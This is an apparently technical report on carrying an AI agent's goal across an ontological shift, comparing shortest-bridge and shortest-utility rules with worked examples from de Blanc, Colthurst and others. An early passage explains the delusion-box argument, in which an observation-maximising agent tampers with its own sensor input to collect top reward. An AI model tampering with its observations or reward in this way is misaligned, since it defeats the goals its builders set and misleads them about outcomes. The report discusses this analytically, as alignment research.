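# Shortest state mapping versus shortest utility function after an ontological shift

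## The problem and the two rules

An agent's ontology is the set of states it uses to describe the world, together with its rules for predicting what follows from what. An ontological shift happens when the agent replaces this model with one whose states are not the ones its goal mentions. Artificial agents face this problem because a programmer has to write the goal in some vocabulary, and an agent that learns may later replace that vocabulary with a better one. Two procedures use simplicity to carry the goal over. One finds the shortest map from new states to old ones and gives each new state the value the old goal gave the state it maps to. The other finds the shortest new goal that gives the old values wherever the two models describe the same case. The question is whether the agent ends up wanting the same things under both procedures.

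The usual starting point is an example from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent knows only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmers can write the goal as a function that takes in the motions of atoms and returns a number. Then the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic objects and states may not refer to atoms at all. The function is unchanged, but it needs the motions of atoms as input, and the agent's model no longer supplies them. The goal is now undefined in the mathematical sense, because the states the agent can foresee lie outside the function's domain. The agent may predict the results of its actions better than before, but it cannot rank them.

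A physicist would redefine temperature in the new terms, but the agent needs a procedure for finding that translation. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), describes the task as connecting ontologies to goals so that a change of ontology does not change the goal's effect. This standard is clear when both models can describe the situation. The trouble comes from situations that only the new model can describe, because the old goal had no effect there to preserve.

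One solution is to define the goal over sequences of sensor readings. An agent's sensors stay the same whatever it believes about the world, so the goal keeps its meaning through every shift. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works this way, maximising the numbers it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc thought this solution unsatisfactory. The agent's builders care about the region, and the readings are only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate.

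*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) uses an argument by the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau to explain why an agent that values only its observations has a good reason to tamper with them. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. With the box, the agent can give itself the top reward of 1 at every step. Without it, the agent earns a lower average reward r. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, using it is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P). With r = 0.8, using the box is the better choice once P passes 5/6, and the agent can push P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

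Hibbard's remedy is to let the agent learn a model first and then compute utility from it. This brings the original problem back, because the programmers cannot know in advance what the learned model will contain. They have to supply specifications, such as a text description or a set of images, for the agent to match against structures in the model. Hibbard concedes that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. So a goal about the world needs a translation, and the remaining problem is how to choose one.

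### States, bridges and shared cases

O₀ is the set of old states and O₁ is the set of new ones. The old goal is a utility function U, which assigns each old state a number for how much the agent values it. The task is to produce a utility function V on the new states.

To do this, De Blanc uses a map φ from O₁ to O₀, which this report calls a bridge. The agent is moving from the old ontology to the new one, but the bridge runs from new to old so that U can be applied to its output. For a new state s, the bridge gives an old state φ(s), and V(s) is the value of U at that state, so V = U∘φ. If a new state has no clean counterpart, the bridge can return a probability distribution over old states, and V(s) is then the average of U under that distribution.

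An agent usually has some idea how a new model lines up with the old one. In his *technical model refinement formalism*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong represents the overlap as a map q from a subset D of the new model's environments onto the old ones, so every old environment has at least one new counterpart and may have many. When physicists add electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics, for example, q drops the electromagnetic features. This report calls D the shared cases and q the known matching. Armstrong uses the term "refactoring" for a reward function on the new model that agrees with the old one through q.

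A toy version of the temperature case has three old states, with U(cold) = 0, U(right) = 1 and U(hot) = 0, and four new ones:

| New state | Known counterpart under q | Value carried over from U |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, low-energy gas | cold | 0 |
| s₂, medium-energy gas | right | 1 |
| s₃, high-energy gas | hot | 0 |
| s₄, a superposition with no single temperature | none | open |

The shared cases are s₁, s₂ and s₃, so refactorings of U can differ only in the value of V(s₄). A bridge that returns a single old state can map s₄ to cold, right or hot, which makes V(s₄) equal to 0, 1 or 0 respectively, so two of these three bridges produce the same V. A bridge that returns "half right, half hot" makes V(s₄) equal to 0.5. Choosing V directly, without a bridge, allows any number for V(s₄). All of these are refactorings of U, and D gives no basis for choosing among them.

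Some map from O₁ to O₀ always exists, but there may be none that preserves what the old states meant. *Natural Latents* (2025) addresses a version of this worry that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with quite different internal variables. Its theorems give conditions under which one agent's internal variables are guaranteed to be a function of another's. The theorems tolerate small errors in those conditions, but they assume that the two agents already agree on what they will observe. An agent usually changes its physics because the new model predicts something different, so the result applies most directly where the old and new models make the same predictions and helps less elsewhere.

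### Description length

Both rules need a measure of how simple a map or a goal is. The standard measure is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the object. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains it with sequences of 10,000 bits. One of them is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it is almost certainly about as long as the sequence, because the program has to quote the whole sequence.

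*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) defines the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a discrete function f as the length of the shortest program that computes it. A bridge from 1,000 new states to three old ones might follow a pattern that takes one line of code to state. If it follows no pattern, the program has to store a table, which alone takes about 1,585 bits. A program cannot print an arbitrary real number, so it is simplest to let the utility functions U and V take only rational values.

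The length of the shortest program for an object depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, as Bédard (2025) proves in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. For example, a LISP program can consist of a Python interpreter followed by the shortest Python program for the object. The interpreter has the same length for every object, so the shortest LISP program is longer than the shortest Python program by at most that length. The same argument works in the other direction.

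How much this helps depends on the size of the problem. Bédard treats the constant as irrelevant because it becomes negligible for long enough strings. Grünwald warns that practical problems often involve small samples, where the winning hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. The four-state example is a very small sample, and its candidate bridges differ by a few bits at most, so a language with a built-in word for "hot" could reverse which is shorter. One bridge is meaningfully shorter than another only if the gap is larger than the constant, or if someone has fixed the language beforehand and can defend the choice.

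K is also uncomputable, which Bédard proves by contradiction. If some program returned K for every string, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with K above some large bound B. That short program would describe the string in fewer than B bits, so the string's K would be below B after all. Real agents would have to approximate K. One option, which Shaw and colleagues use in their theory, is to count only programs that halt within set limits on time and memory. As the limits rise, the resulting estimate falls towards K, up to a constant.

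A few of the agent's old records may be mistaken, and a program that reproduces the mistakes is needlessly long. The two-part code therefore allows a hypothesis to fit the data imperfectly. It adds the length of the hypothesis to the length of the data when encoded using that hypothesis, and picks the hypothesis with the lowest total. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but its coefficients take many bits to write down. A straight line takes few bits but leaves large errors to encode. The lowest total usually comes from a fairly simple curve with small errors. When a hypothesis gives probabilities, the length of the encoded data is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the data, so less probable data take more bits.

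### The two rules

The shortest-bridge rule works in two steps:

- minimise K(φ) subject to φ(s) = q(s) for every s in D;
- set V = U∘φ.

The shortest-utility rule has one:

- minimise K(V) subject to V(s) = U(q(s)) for every s in D.

Under the shortest-bridge rule, we choose the bridge without using U, then use U to assign values to the images. Under the shortest-utility rule, q matters only through the values U gives its images, so differences between old states with the same value have no effect.

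Both rules build on ideas in de Blanc's paper, though he proposed neither. He composed U with a bridge, but chose the bridge by how well each model could simulate the other, not by its length. In his closing remarks he also suggested giving utilities for only some states of a single model and having the agent generalise to the rest. He named no criterion for generalising well. The shortest-utility rule provides one, whether or not one accepts the objection that no such rule can settle what the agent should value.

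For noisy matchings, the two-part code replaces the exact constraint. The shortest-bridge rule then minimises

K(φ) − Σ log₂ φ(q(s) | s),

where the sum runs over the shared cases and φ(q(s) | s) is the probability that the bridge gives to the recorded counterpart of s. This has the same form as the score that Shaw and colleagues use for labels given inputs. Suppose D holds 1,000 cases and a short bridge gets 990 of them right, giving 99% to its preferred old state each time and half a percent to each of the other two. The recorded matching then costs about 91 bits on top of the bridge. A longer bridge that gets every case right wins only if it needs fewer than 91 extra bits. Listing the ten exceptions one by one takes about 88 bits before counting the code that reads the list, so rote memory gains next to nothing, while a real pattern behind the exceptions could pay for itself.

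Here the shortest-utility rule also needs an assumption about how far the recorded values may stray from V, because V returns only a number and gives no probabilities. Grünwald similarly adds normally distributed noise to a polynomial. The result can depend on the assumption chosen.

One might expect the two rules to agree. U is a fixed function, so a short bridge followed by U is already a fairly short utility function that fits the shared cases. Both rules also start from the same overlap and prefer short programs, so a pattern that shortens one answer would seem likely to shorten the other.

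## Choosing the shortest map from new states to old states

The shortest-bridge rule descends from de Blanc's criterion, which scores a bridge by its prediction error rather than its length. A bridge chosen by length alone can go badly wrong, and prediction error is the natural thing to combine with length.

### De Blanc's criterion

De Blanc works with finite state models, which have a fixed list of states that the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends only on the new state. Both the move and the reading can involve chance. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ has one column per current state, which lists the probability of each next state. A single output matrix A lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state.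 The old model has the matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, the new model has T₁ˣ and A₁, and both have the same actions and sensor readings.

The bridge φ is also a matrix, with one column per new state, each a probability distribution over old states. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the state labels. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one-to-one, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should be close to a one-to-one match. A one-to-one match has an inverse, so he also looks for a second matrix from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it is usually not a true inverse.

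To see how he tests the pair, suppose the agent is in some new state and wants to know what action x will do. It can consult the new model directly, using T₁ˣ. Or it can take a detour: translate the state into old terms with φ, predict the result with T₀ˣ, and translate back with φ⁻¹. For a good pair the two answers agree, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in reverse, with φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ close to T₀ˣ. Sensor readings need no translation, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the sensor terms that does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The paper's prose gives the version here.)

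De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is the sum over outcomes i of P(i) log₂(P(i)/Q(i)). This is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes drawn from P using a code designed for Q, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same. If the new model is certain about the next state and the detour gives that state a probability of 0.715, the divergence is −log₂ 0.715, or about 0.48 bits. If the detour gives it a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, so a single wrongly excluded outcome rules out a bridge. De Blanc adds up the divergences for every column of every matrix, in both directions, and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ with the lowest total.

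He searches by hill-climbing, starting from random matrices and making small changes that lower the total until none helps. This can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. His program found several of these, and he reports the best result from ten runs.

### The corridor

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors tell it only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thought the most plausible goal was still to stand at the right end. A less plausible one was to stand one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected.

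The best run produced this bridge:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gives 1 to old place 4 and 0 to the rest, so the new goal is the bottom row, which is 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else. This preserves the goal, but the test is not demanding, because the sensor readings distinguish the right end in both models. The sensor terms alone favour a bridge that matches the two right ends and sends nothing else there.

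A goal that depends on the middle of the corridor is more revealing. Let U be the number of the place, so that the agent prefers to be further right. The five new places then get the values 1, 2, 2.49, 3 and 4. (The middle value is 2.5 if the rounded column is made to add up to 1.) The order is right and the ends keep their old values, but the steps next to the ends are worth about twice as much as the steps next to the middle. Even steps would give 1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25 and 4. It is hard to say which is correct, because the agent's builders might have meant the number of steps from the wall or the fraction of the corridor behind the agent, and in the old model they had no reason to choose between the two.

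De Blanc observes that φ⁻¹φ is close to an identity matrix, so an agent that translates a state into old terms and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of the two ends. New places 2 and 4 come back as themselves with probability 0.715. The middle place does so with probability only 0.276, which is lower than its probability of coming back as either neighbour.

### Where length comes in

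This criterion does not penalise complicated bridges, so a bridge that takes a million bits to write down beats one that takes ten if its predictions are slightly better.

The shortest-bridge rule has the opposite weakness. Suppose the only shared cases are the two ends of the corridor. The bridge min(s, 4) keeps every place's number except 5, which it changes to 4. It is very short and matches both ends, but it sends new places 4 and 5 to the old right end, so the agent would value stopping one step short of its goal as much as reaching it. De Blanc's criterion excludes this bridge because the divergence is infinite. In the old model, an agent at the right end always sees that it is there, while an agent at new place 4 sees that it is at neither end.

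Predictive accuracy alone also cannot pick out the right map, at least when the new model is very rich. Interpretability researchers face a similar matching problem when they ask whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm, because they need a map between the network's internal states and the steps of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. They also fitted such maps to language models with random, untrained weights, and the maps scored 100% on a test that swaps internal states between inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The untrained networks could not do the task, so the match came entirely from the map. De Blanc's φ has much less freedom, because it acts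 on a short list of states and has to work for every action, but the result is still a good reason to limit the complexity of a bridge. Sutter and colleagues add that once researchers drop the usual restriction to linear maps, they have no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Length can supply a limit in two ways. The cautious way is to use it as a tie-breaker: find the bridges that predict about equally well, and take the shortest. The other is a two-part code, which minimises

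K(φ) + n·E(φ).

Here E(φ) is the prediction error in bits for one pass through all states and actions, using the best φ⁻¹ for that φ, and n is the number of passes equivalent to the agent's experience. Any known matches between new and old states add their own penalty, as in the score for noisy matchings. *Schema mapping discovery from data instances* applies a related idea to databases, choosing the mapping that needs the smallest repair to describe the target database perfectly.

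In the corridor, the two-part code changes the value of the middle place. By de Blanc's total, the published bridge takes about 9.9 bits per pass. Two plainer bridges avoid fractions by sending the middle place to either old place 2 or old place 3, with the rest of the matching unchanged. Each takes about 10.5 bits per pass, with φ⁻¹ chosen to suit. If the published bridge takes ten more bits to write down, it needs about eighteen passes to make up the difference. With fewer passes, the code selects a plain bridge, and the middle place is worth 2 or 3 instead of 2.5. The two plain bridges are symmetric and have equal errors, and their programs may differ only in whether one constant is a 2 or a 3, so the choice between them depends on a detail of the programming language. The original goal of standing at the right end comes out the same under all three bridges.

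This result also depends on how precisely the matrix is written and which errors are counted. Writing "one half" takes a bit or two, but writing all 20 matrix entries to three decimal places takes about 200 bits, which would favour the plain bridges for far longer. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where the precision of the parameters affects the trade-off between the two parts of the code. Half of de Blanc's error terms measure how well the new model reproduces the old one, which the agent no longer believes. Without those terms, the mixed bridge and the plain ones all take about 7.5 bits per pass, so the choice between them depends only on their length, however much experience the agent has.

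For large models, de Blanc's criterion and the two-part code conflict less than the corridor suggests. The agent already has both models, so it is reasonable to measure a bridge's length given the models, as a conditional complexity, K(x | y) in the notation of Hu's *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A program that takes any two models and searches for de Blanc's best bridge, to some fixed precision, has the same length c whatever the models are. The bridge chosen by the two-part code can therefore be worse than de Blanc's by at most c bits in total, or c/n bits per pass over n passes, which shrinks towards zero as the agent gains experience. So length matters most when the agent has little experience of the new model, or when several bridges predict equally well.

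Hu notes that an agent cannot in general certify that it has found the shortest bridge, because K is uncomputable. If the agent found a shorter program years later, it would have to change its goal or stop following the rule.

### One bridge for every goal

The main advantage of leaving U out of the choice is that the same φ can translate any goal written in terms of the four old places. It translated both corridor goals above, and it would also translate instructions that the builders give after the shift, while they are still thinking in the old terms. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that learn hidden states from observations. If the condition for a good model does not mention any task, one model can serve many tasks, as long as the tasks are defined on its states. The paper's other condition, that predicting from an encoded state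 should agree with encoding the state that actually follows, resembles de Blanc's detour.

If the utility function U plays no part in choosing the map, the agent also cannot prefer a map because it makes the goal easy to reach. However, the shortest map may still depend on the agent's sensors instead of the things they measure.

A measure that includes the goal lacks this generality. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) defines a distance between states in two different models for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a reward. Two states are far apart if the same action earns different rewards in them, or leads to next states that are themselves far apart. If the rewards change, the distances change, and the best bridge might change too. The distance also requires rewards in both models, and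 an agent undergoing an ontological shift does not have them for the new one.

The agent could give each new state the reward of its old counterpart. Suppose it had an optimal plan in the old model and, in each new state, does what that plan recommends for the counterpart. A theorem by Tao and colleagues shows that its loss is then at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between a new state and its counterpart, where the discount factor γ is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. So a map that predicts well enough lets the agent reuse its old plans as well as its old goals.

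This guarantee is uninformative in some cases. In the corridor, suppose γ = 0.9, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at the right end, and the plain bridge sends the middle to old place 2. New place 2 is three steps from the right end and its counterpart is two, so they are at least 0.81 apart. The guarantee is then only that the agent loses at most some number above 16, but the agent can never earn more than 10. It actually loses nothing, because walking right is still the best plan.

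The second advantage of fitting a bridge is that the agent can learn from cases it does not care about. In the temperature example, U gives 0 to both cold and hot. A known match shows whether a new state is cold, right or hot, which is log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits of information if the three are equally common. The value alone carries about 0.92 bits. The gap widens as the goal gets narrower. With 1,000 equally common old states, of which the agent values one, a match carries about 10 bits and a value about 0.01. The agent therefore has far more chances to catch a short but wrong pattern when fitting a bridge. This helps only if the matches are correct and the old categories are worth learning.

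### New states with no good counterpart

The old categories may not be worth keeping. If φ maps each new state to a single old state, all new states that map to the same old state get the same value. Suppose an agent from before germ theory aims to supply a town with clear water. Its new model distinguishes clear water that carries cholera from clear water that does not. φ maps both to "clear water", so the agent values them equally. Similarly, a value that rose smoothly along a line can rise in steps when the new model divides the line more finely.

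A defender of mapping new states to old ones can reply that the old goal did not cover germs, so nothing has been lost. The reply is stronger if the old goal also covered the townspeople's health. The agent's new model predicts that cholera makes people ill, and illness has a counterpart in the old model, so the agent has a reason to avoid the infected water. The agent's predictions can usually account for a distinction that the map drops if it matters only through its consequences, but not if people would value it for its own sake.

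A map that returns probabilities smooths the steps in the translated utility, but it averages in a strange way. An agent in the middle of the five-place corridor knows exactly where it is, but its translated goal values the middle as a coin toss between old places 2 and 3. If U is the square of the place number, the coin toss is worth 6.5, while squaring 2.5 gives 6.25. So the agent's attitude to gambles affects how it values a place where there is no gamble. De Blanc separates uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about which state the world is in. The halves in his middle column measure how badly the old states describe the new one, which is neither kind of uncertainty.

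Some new states match the old ones so badly that any mapping looks arbitrary. Suppose an agent used to model each person as having an indivisible soul, which carries all their memories and is either present or departed. The agent then learns neuroscience and meets a patient who has lost half of their memories to a brain injury. A bridge has to map this patient to something in the old model. "Half present" produces a number, but nothing in the old goal implies that half a soul is worth half as much as a whole one. A bridge also cannot assign the patient a value outside the range of the old goal, even if the right conclusion is that the case is worse than anything the old model described.

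When Hibbard's agent finds nothing in its model that matches a specification, the failure is at least visible. A bridge assigns every new state a counterpart, so it never fails in this visible way. Adding "no counterpart" to the possible outputs would require someone to decide its value. Preferring short bridges could also favor this output too much, since a very short program may be enough to assign it to everything outside the shared cases. Prediction error is a better warning sign. If even the best bridge predicts poorly, the agent has grounds to stop and ask its builders before acting on the translated goal, which is one more reason to keep the error in the score. The warning would not catch every bad case, because a state can behave just like its counterpart and still differ from it in something people care about.

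The theorems in *Natural Latents* guarantee a good counterpart for some concepts, such as temperature. Take several well-separated chunks of a gas at thermal equilibrium. Any one chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the others. For any concept that meets both conditions, every other model that makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains what they have in common contains enough information to recover the concept. A goal about the temperature of such a gas should therefore survive a change of physics that doesn't change those predictions. Away from equilibrium, the chunks have different temperatures, so one chunk no longer determines the temperature of the rest and the guarantee doesn't apply.

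### Bridges that come with the theory

All of this assumes that the agent has to search for a map from new states to old ones. An alternative view is that the search is mostly unnecessary, because the evidence that persuades a scientist to adopt a new theory usually shows how it corresponds to the old one. Special relativity replaced Newton's unlimited range of velocities with one that stops at the speed of light. It also included rules for how velocities combine and how acceleration changes them, and it explained why Newton's rules work so well at low speeds. An agent that learned relativity from experiments would learn all of this too.

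This reply is convincing for the shared cases and much less so beyond them, as the same example illustrates. 

Suppose a spaceship is moving at 0.9c and a goal written in Newtonian terms assigns value to speed. The obvious bridge maps 0.9c to a Newtonian speed of 0.9c. With this bridge, Newtonian physics correctly predicts that a journey of nine light-years takes ten years by clocks on Earth, but it overestimates how much the engines increase the ship's speed. A burn that would take the ship from rest to 0.1c would take it from 0.9c to the speed of light under Newtonian physics, but only to about 0.917c under relativity.

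Another bridge maps a speed v to c·artanh(v/c), its rapidity in units of speed, so 0.9c becomes about 1.47c. Rapidities add the way Newton thought velocities did, so the old model now predicts the burn correctly to within a fraction of a percent. But it predicts that the journey takes about six years instead of ten. At one percent of the speed of light, the two bridges differ by about one part in 30,000, so they would be hard to tell apart in ordinary experience.

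The program that keeps the number is shorter. De Blanc's criterion could favour either bridge, depending on whether the agent's model is mostly about engines or arrival times. Relativity supplies both bridges but doesn't determine which one the goal should use. A builder who wanted the ship to arrive early would choose the first, and one who cared about how much the engines had achieved would choose the second. This makes it harder to claim that one bridge serves every goal, because the right bridge here seems to depend on why the agent valued speed.

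## Choosing the shortest new utility function that fits the shared cases

A state mapping can produce a poor goal even when no other mapping is plausible. This is the main complaint of Colthurst (2013) in *Thoughts on "Ontological Crises"*, a short reply to de Blanc. He accepts that U∘φ gives every new state a number, but doubts that it is the utility function the agent wants. He proposes choosing the new utility function directly instead.

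The method starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible utility function V on the new states before the agent looks at the old goal. The agent then keeps only the functions that agree with U, meaning that for each old state x, the average of V over the new states that φ maps to x equals U(x). It adopts the most probable of these. The method still needs the bridge φ, but only to group the new states. If the prior halves the probability of V for every extra bit in its shortest program, the most probable function is also the shortest, and the method becomes the shortest-utility rule with a looser constraint.

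Colthurst wants the prior to reflect more than length. He prefers smooth functions, which give similar values to states that are one or a few actions apart. He also prefers symmetric functions. If the agent can relabel the states without changing how its actions work, V should usually stay the same too. For example, an agent that discovers its absolute position in the galaxy should not start caring about that position if physics is the same everywhere. Finally, the program for V should be fast as well as short, because a planning agent may need its value millions of times. Description length ignores running time, so a one-line program counts as simple even if it simulates the whole universe before returning a value. Colthurst calls such preferences "meta-preferences" and thinks the designers have to supply them.

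De Blanc closes by suggesting something close to this: giving utilities for only some states of a single model. In the corridor, that model might contain all nine places, four from the old version and five from the new, with utilities only for the old four.

### The line with a hundred positions

In Colthurst's example, the agent believes it is on a line with positions 0 to 9. Its utility function is U(x) = x, so it wants to get to position 9. It then discovers that the line has positions 0 to 99. The obvious way to map a new position y to an old one is floor(y/10), which divides y by ten and drops the remainder.

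The translated goal's value rises only once every ten positions. Positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, so the agent has no reason to go past 90. An agent at position 70 that plans nine moves ahead also has no reason to move, because it can reach only 79, which is worth the same as 70.

Colthurst prefers a slope such as y/10. This doesn't quite meet his constraint, because it averages x + 0.45 over each block of ten, for example 0.45 over positions 0 to 9. The slope y/10 − 0.45 meets it exactly. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how the agent ranks its actions, unless the agent adds up utility over time and can choose how long to keep going.

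A commenter on Colthurst's post correctly replied that de Blanc's bridges can return probabilities, so they don't have to produce steps. A bridge can map each new position to a mixture of two neighbouring old ones, with the proportions changing gradually, which gives V(y) = y/11. For example, position 94 becomes about 45% old position 8 and 55% old position 9.

| New position | Staircase | Slope, y/10 − 0.45 | Mixed bridge, y/11 |
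|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 89 | 8 | 8.45 | 8.09 |
| 90 | 9 | 8.55 | 8.18 |
| 99 | 9 | 9.45 | 9 |
| Average of 90–99 | 9 | 9 | 8.59 |

However, the mixed bridge breaks the average constraint, as does any bridge that slopes at the far end. A bridge never gives a value above 9, so the last ten positions can average 9 only if each is worth exactly 9. The commenter's reply therefore works if φ can be chosen freely and the averages don't have to hold, but Colthurst treats φ as given and requires the averages.

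Whether his prior picks the slope depends on how it measures smoothness. If it minimises the largest single step, the slope is the only solution. The averages of neighbouring blocks differ by 1, and this difference is the mean of ten rises, each spanning ten steps. If no step exceeds 0.1, no rise can exceed 1, so every rise must be exactly 1 and every step exactly 0.1. If the prior instead minimises the sum of squared steps, it picks a slightly different curve, which flattens near both ends. The last step of that curve, from 98 to 99, is only about 0.013. If the prior minimises the sum of absolute steps, the staircase scores better than the slope, with a total of 9 rather than 9.9.

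If every new position is a shared case matched by floor(y/10), the strict form of the shortest-utility rule can't produce the slope, because V has to equal the staircase everywhere. The rule can produce the slope if the agent is sure of only ten matches, say new positions 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90. The staircase and the slope y/10 both fit these matches, and their programs are almost equally long. For example, the expression y/10 computes the slope in Python 3 and the staircase in C if y is an integer.

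An agent could also avoid choosing a single utility function. Colthurst compares his proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. As LessWrong's *Value learning* explains, Dewey's agent takes into account a whole pool of possible utility functions, with probabilities that depend on its interactions. If it gave the staircase 60% and the slope 40%, position 99 would be worth 0.36 more than position 90. The staircase alone gives the last ten positions equal utility and would leave the agent indifferent among them, but even a small probability on the slope is enough to send the agent to the end.

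### Should the averages stay the same?

Colthurst does not defend the average constraint, but London and Mohseni (2025) make a good argument for something close to it in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. They study agents that split an option into finer ones and then work out how much they value each. They argue that, before the split, the original option's value should equal the agent's expectation of the probability-weighted average of the finer values. An agent that expected a higher average would already be undervaluing the option.

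They also prove that an agent that is uncertain about the finer values should expect to gain from this process, because it can choose the best of the finer options instead of getting their average. On the line, the slope gives a gain of 0.45, because the agent could previously choose only the last block as a whole and can now choose position 99. The staircase gives no gain.

The weights in this average are probabilities, so they need not be uniform. They depend on the agent's old habits, which can therefore change the shape of its new utility function. If the agent always entered a block at its left edge and stayed there, the constraint would apply only to positions 0, 10, 20 and so on, and the exact solution would be y/10. The weights can also differ between blocks. Suppose an agent wandered evenly through the first nine blocks but always stopped as soon as it reached the last one. Then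 V(90) has to be 9, while V must still average 8 over positions 80 to 89. If V rises by 0.1 a step through the earlier blocks, it reaches 8.45 at position 89 and then has to jump by 0.55, more than five times its usual step.

Colthurst's version is also stricter than the argument supports. London and Mohseni require the average to stay the same only in expectation, so the agent may find after the split that an option is better or worse than it thought. Suppose the agent that supplies clear water valued it at 1, then learns that half of its sources carry cholera and decides that infected water is worth −10. Colthurst's constraint requires uninfected water to be worth 12, which is absurd. It would make more sense for the agent to conclude that it had been overvaluing clear water.

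London and Mohseni use Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, which assigns values directly to events such as "the agent is somewhere in the last tenth of the line". *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a LessWrong essay in favour of this approach, argues that an agent can value such events without first valuing every complete description of the world. The value of an event only has to be consistent with the values of its parts. A reviewer of the essay replied that this is at best a hint of a solution to the ontology problem, because it doesn't explain how the agent forms and values new propositions.

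The line illustrates the reviewer's point, because many strange functions have the right averages. For example, position 85 could be worth 18 and the other nine positions in its block about 6.9 each. The block still averages 8, but the agent now heads for position 85. The blogger srconstantin proposed a useful test: the best decision should remain the best when the agent translates the new goal back into its old ontology. This function fails because position 85 belongs to old position 8, and the old goal preferred 9. Matching the averages therefore doesn't even guarantee that the agent's favourite state is preserved, so that depends on the prior.

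### Counting the old function as free

The length of V can be K(V), which counts the whole program, or K(V | U), which lets the program call U without counting U's length. On the line, the choice makes almost no difference because U(x) = x is so short, but it matters when U is complicated.

Suppose there are 1,000 old states, each worth 0 or 1 with no pattern, so K(U) is about 1,000 bits. Each has an obvious counterpart in the new model, but the agent has confirmed only the first 100 matches. One candidate for V gives each new state the value of its old counterpart. Another stores the 100 confirmed values and gives 0 to everything else. Without U as an input, the first takes over 1,000 bits to specify and the second a little over 100. Minimising K(V) therefore selects the second, which discards the old values of the other 900 states. The gap is far too large to come from the choice of programming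 language. If all the confirmed values are the same, the shortest V is a constant.

Minimizing K(V | U) selects the faithful function instead. Given U, that function needs only the bridge, which might take 20 bits. Even the shortest description of the forgetful function needs the same bridge plus a clause to block the other 900 values.

The two measures mostly agree if the shared cases cover every old state and the matching is easy to describe. Any V that fits then contains all of U, because someone could recover U by reading off the values of the matched states. Every candidate's description length therefore includes the information in U, and the comparison depends only on what each candidate adds.

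It seems reasonable to let the agent use U when describing V, since it already has U. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes a similar recommendation about predicting how a sequence will continue. The choice of programming language can decide the prediction for a short sequence, but putting a lot of prior knowledge in front of the sequence largely removes the problem. However, access to U also favors the old categories. Any V that comes from a short bridge automatically has a short description given U, whereas a V that uses the new model's own concepts must be described in full. Using K(V | U) therefore loses part of the advantage for someone who chose this rule to escape the old categories.

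### Solving a smaller problem

A general principle in machine learning, which a tutorial by Cherkassky (2007) attributes to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, is to avoid solving a harder, more general problem as a step towards the one you care about. This supports choosing V directly, because the agent needs to know how much new states are worth, and finding a bridge is a more general problem. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to map 100 new positions to ten old ones, so specifying an arbitrary map takes about 332 bits. Specifying an arbitrary goal that gives each position 0 or 1 takes only 100 bits.

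Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston (1999), in *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions*, applied the principle by estimating a function's values at chosen points without first estimating the function itself. They showed that this can be more accurate than the usual two-step method. The shortest-utility rule doesn't go this far, because it still finds a complete V. An agent that went this far would work out values only for the outcomes it was considering.

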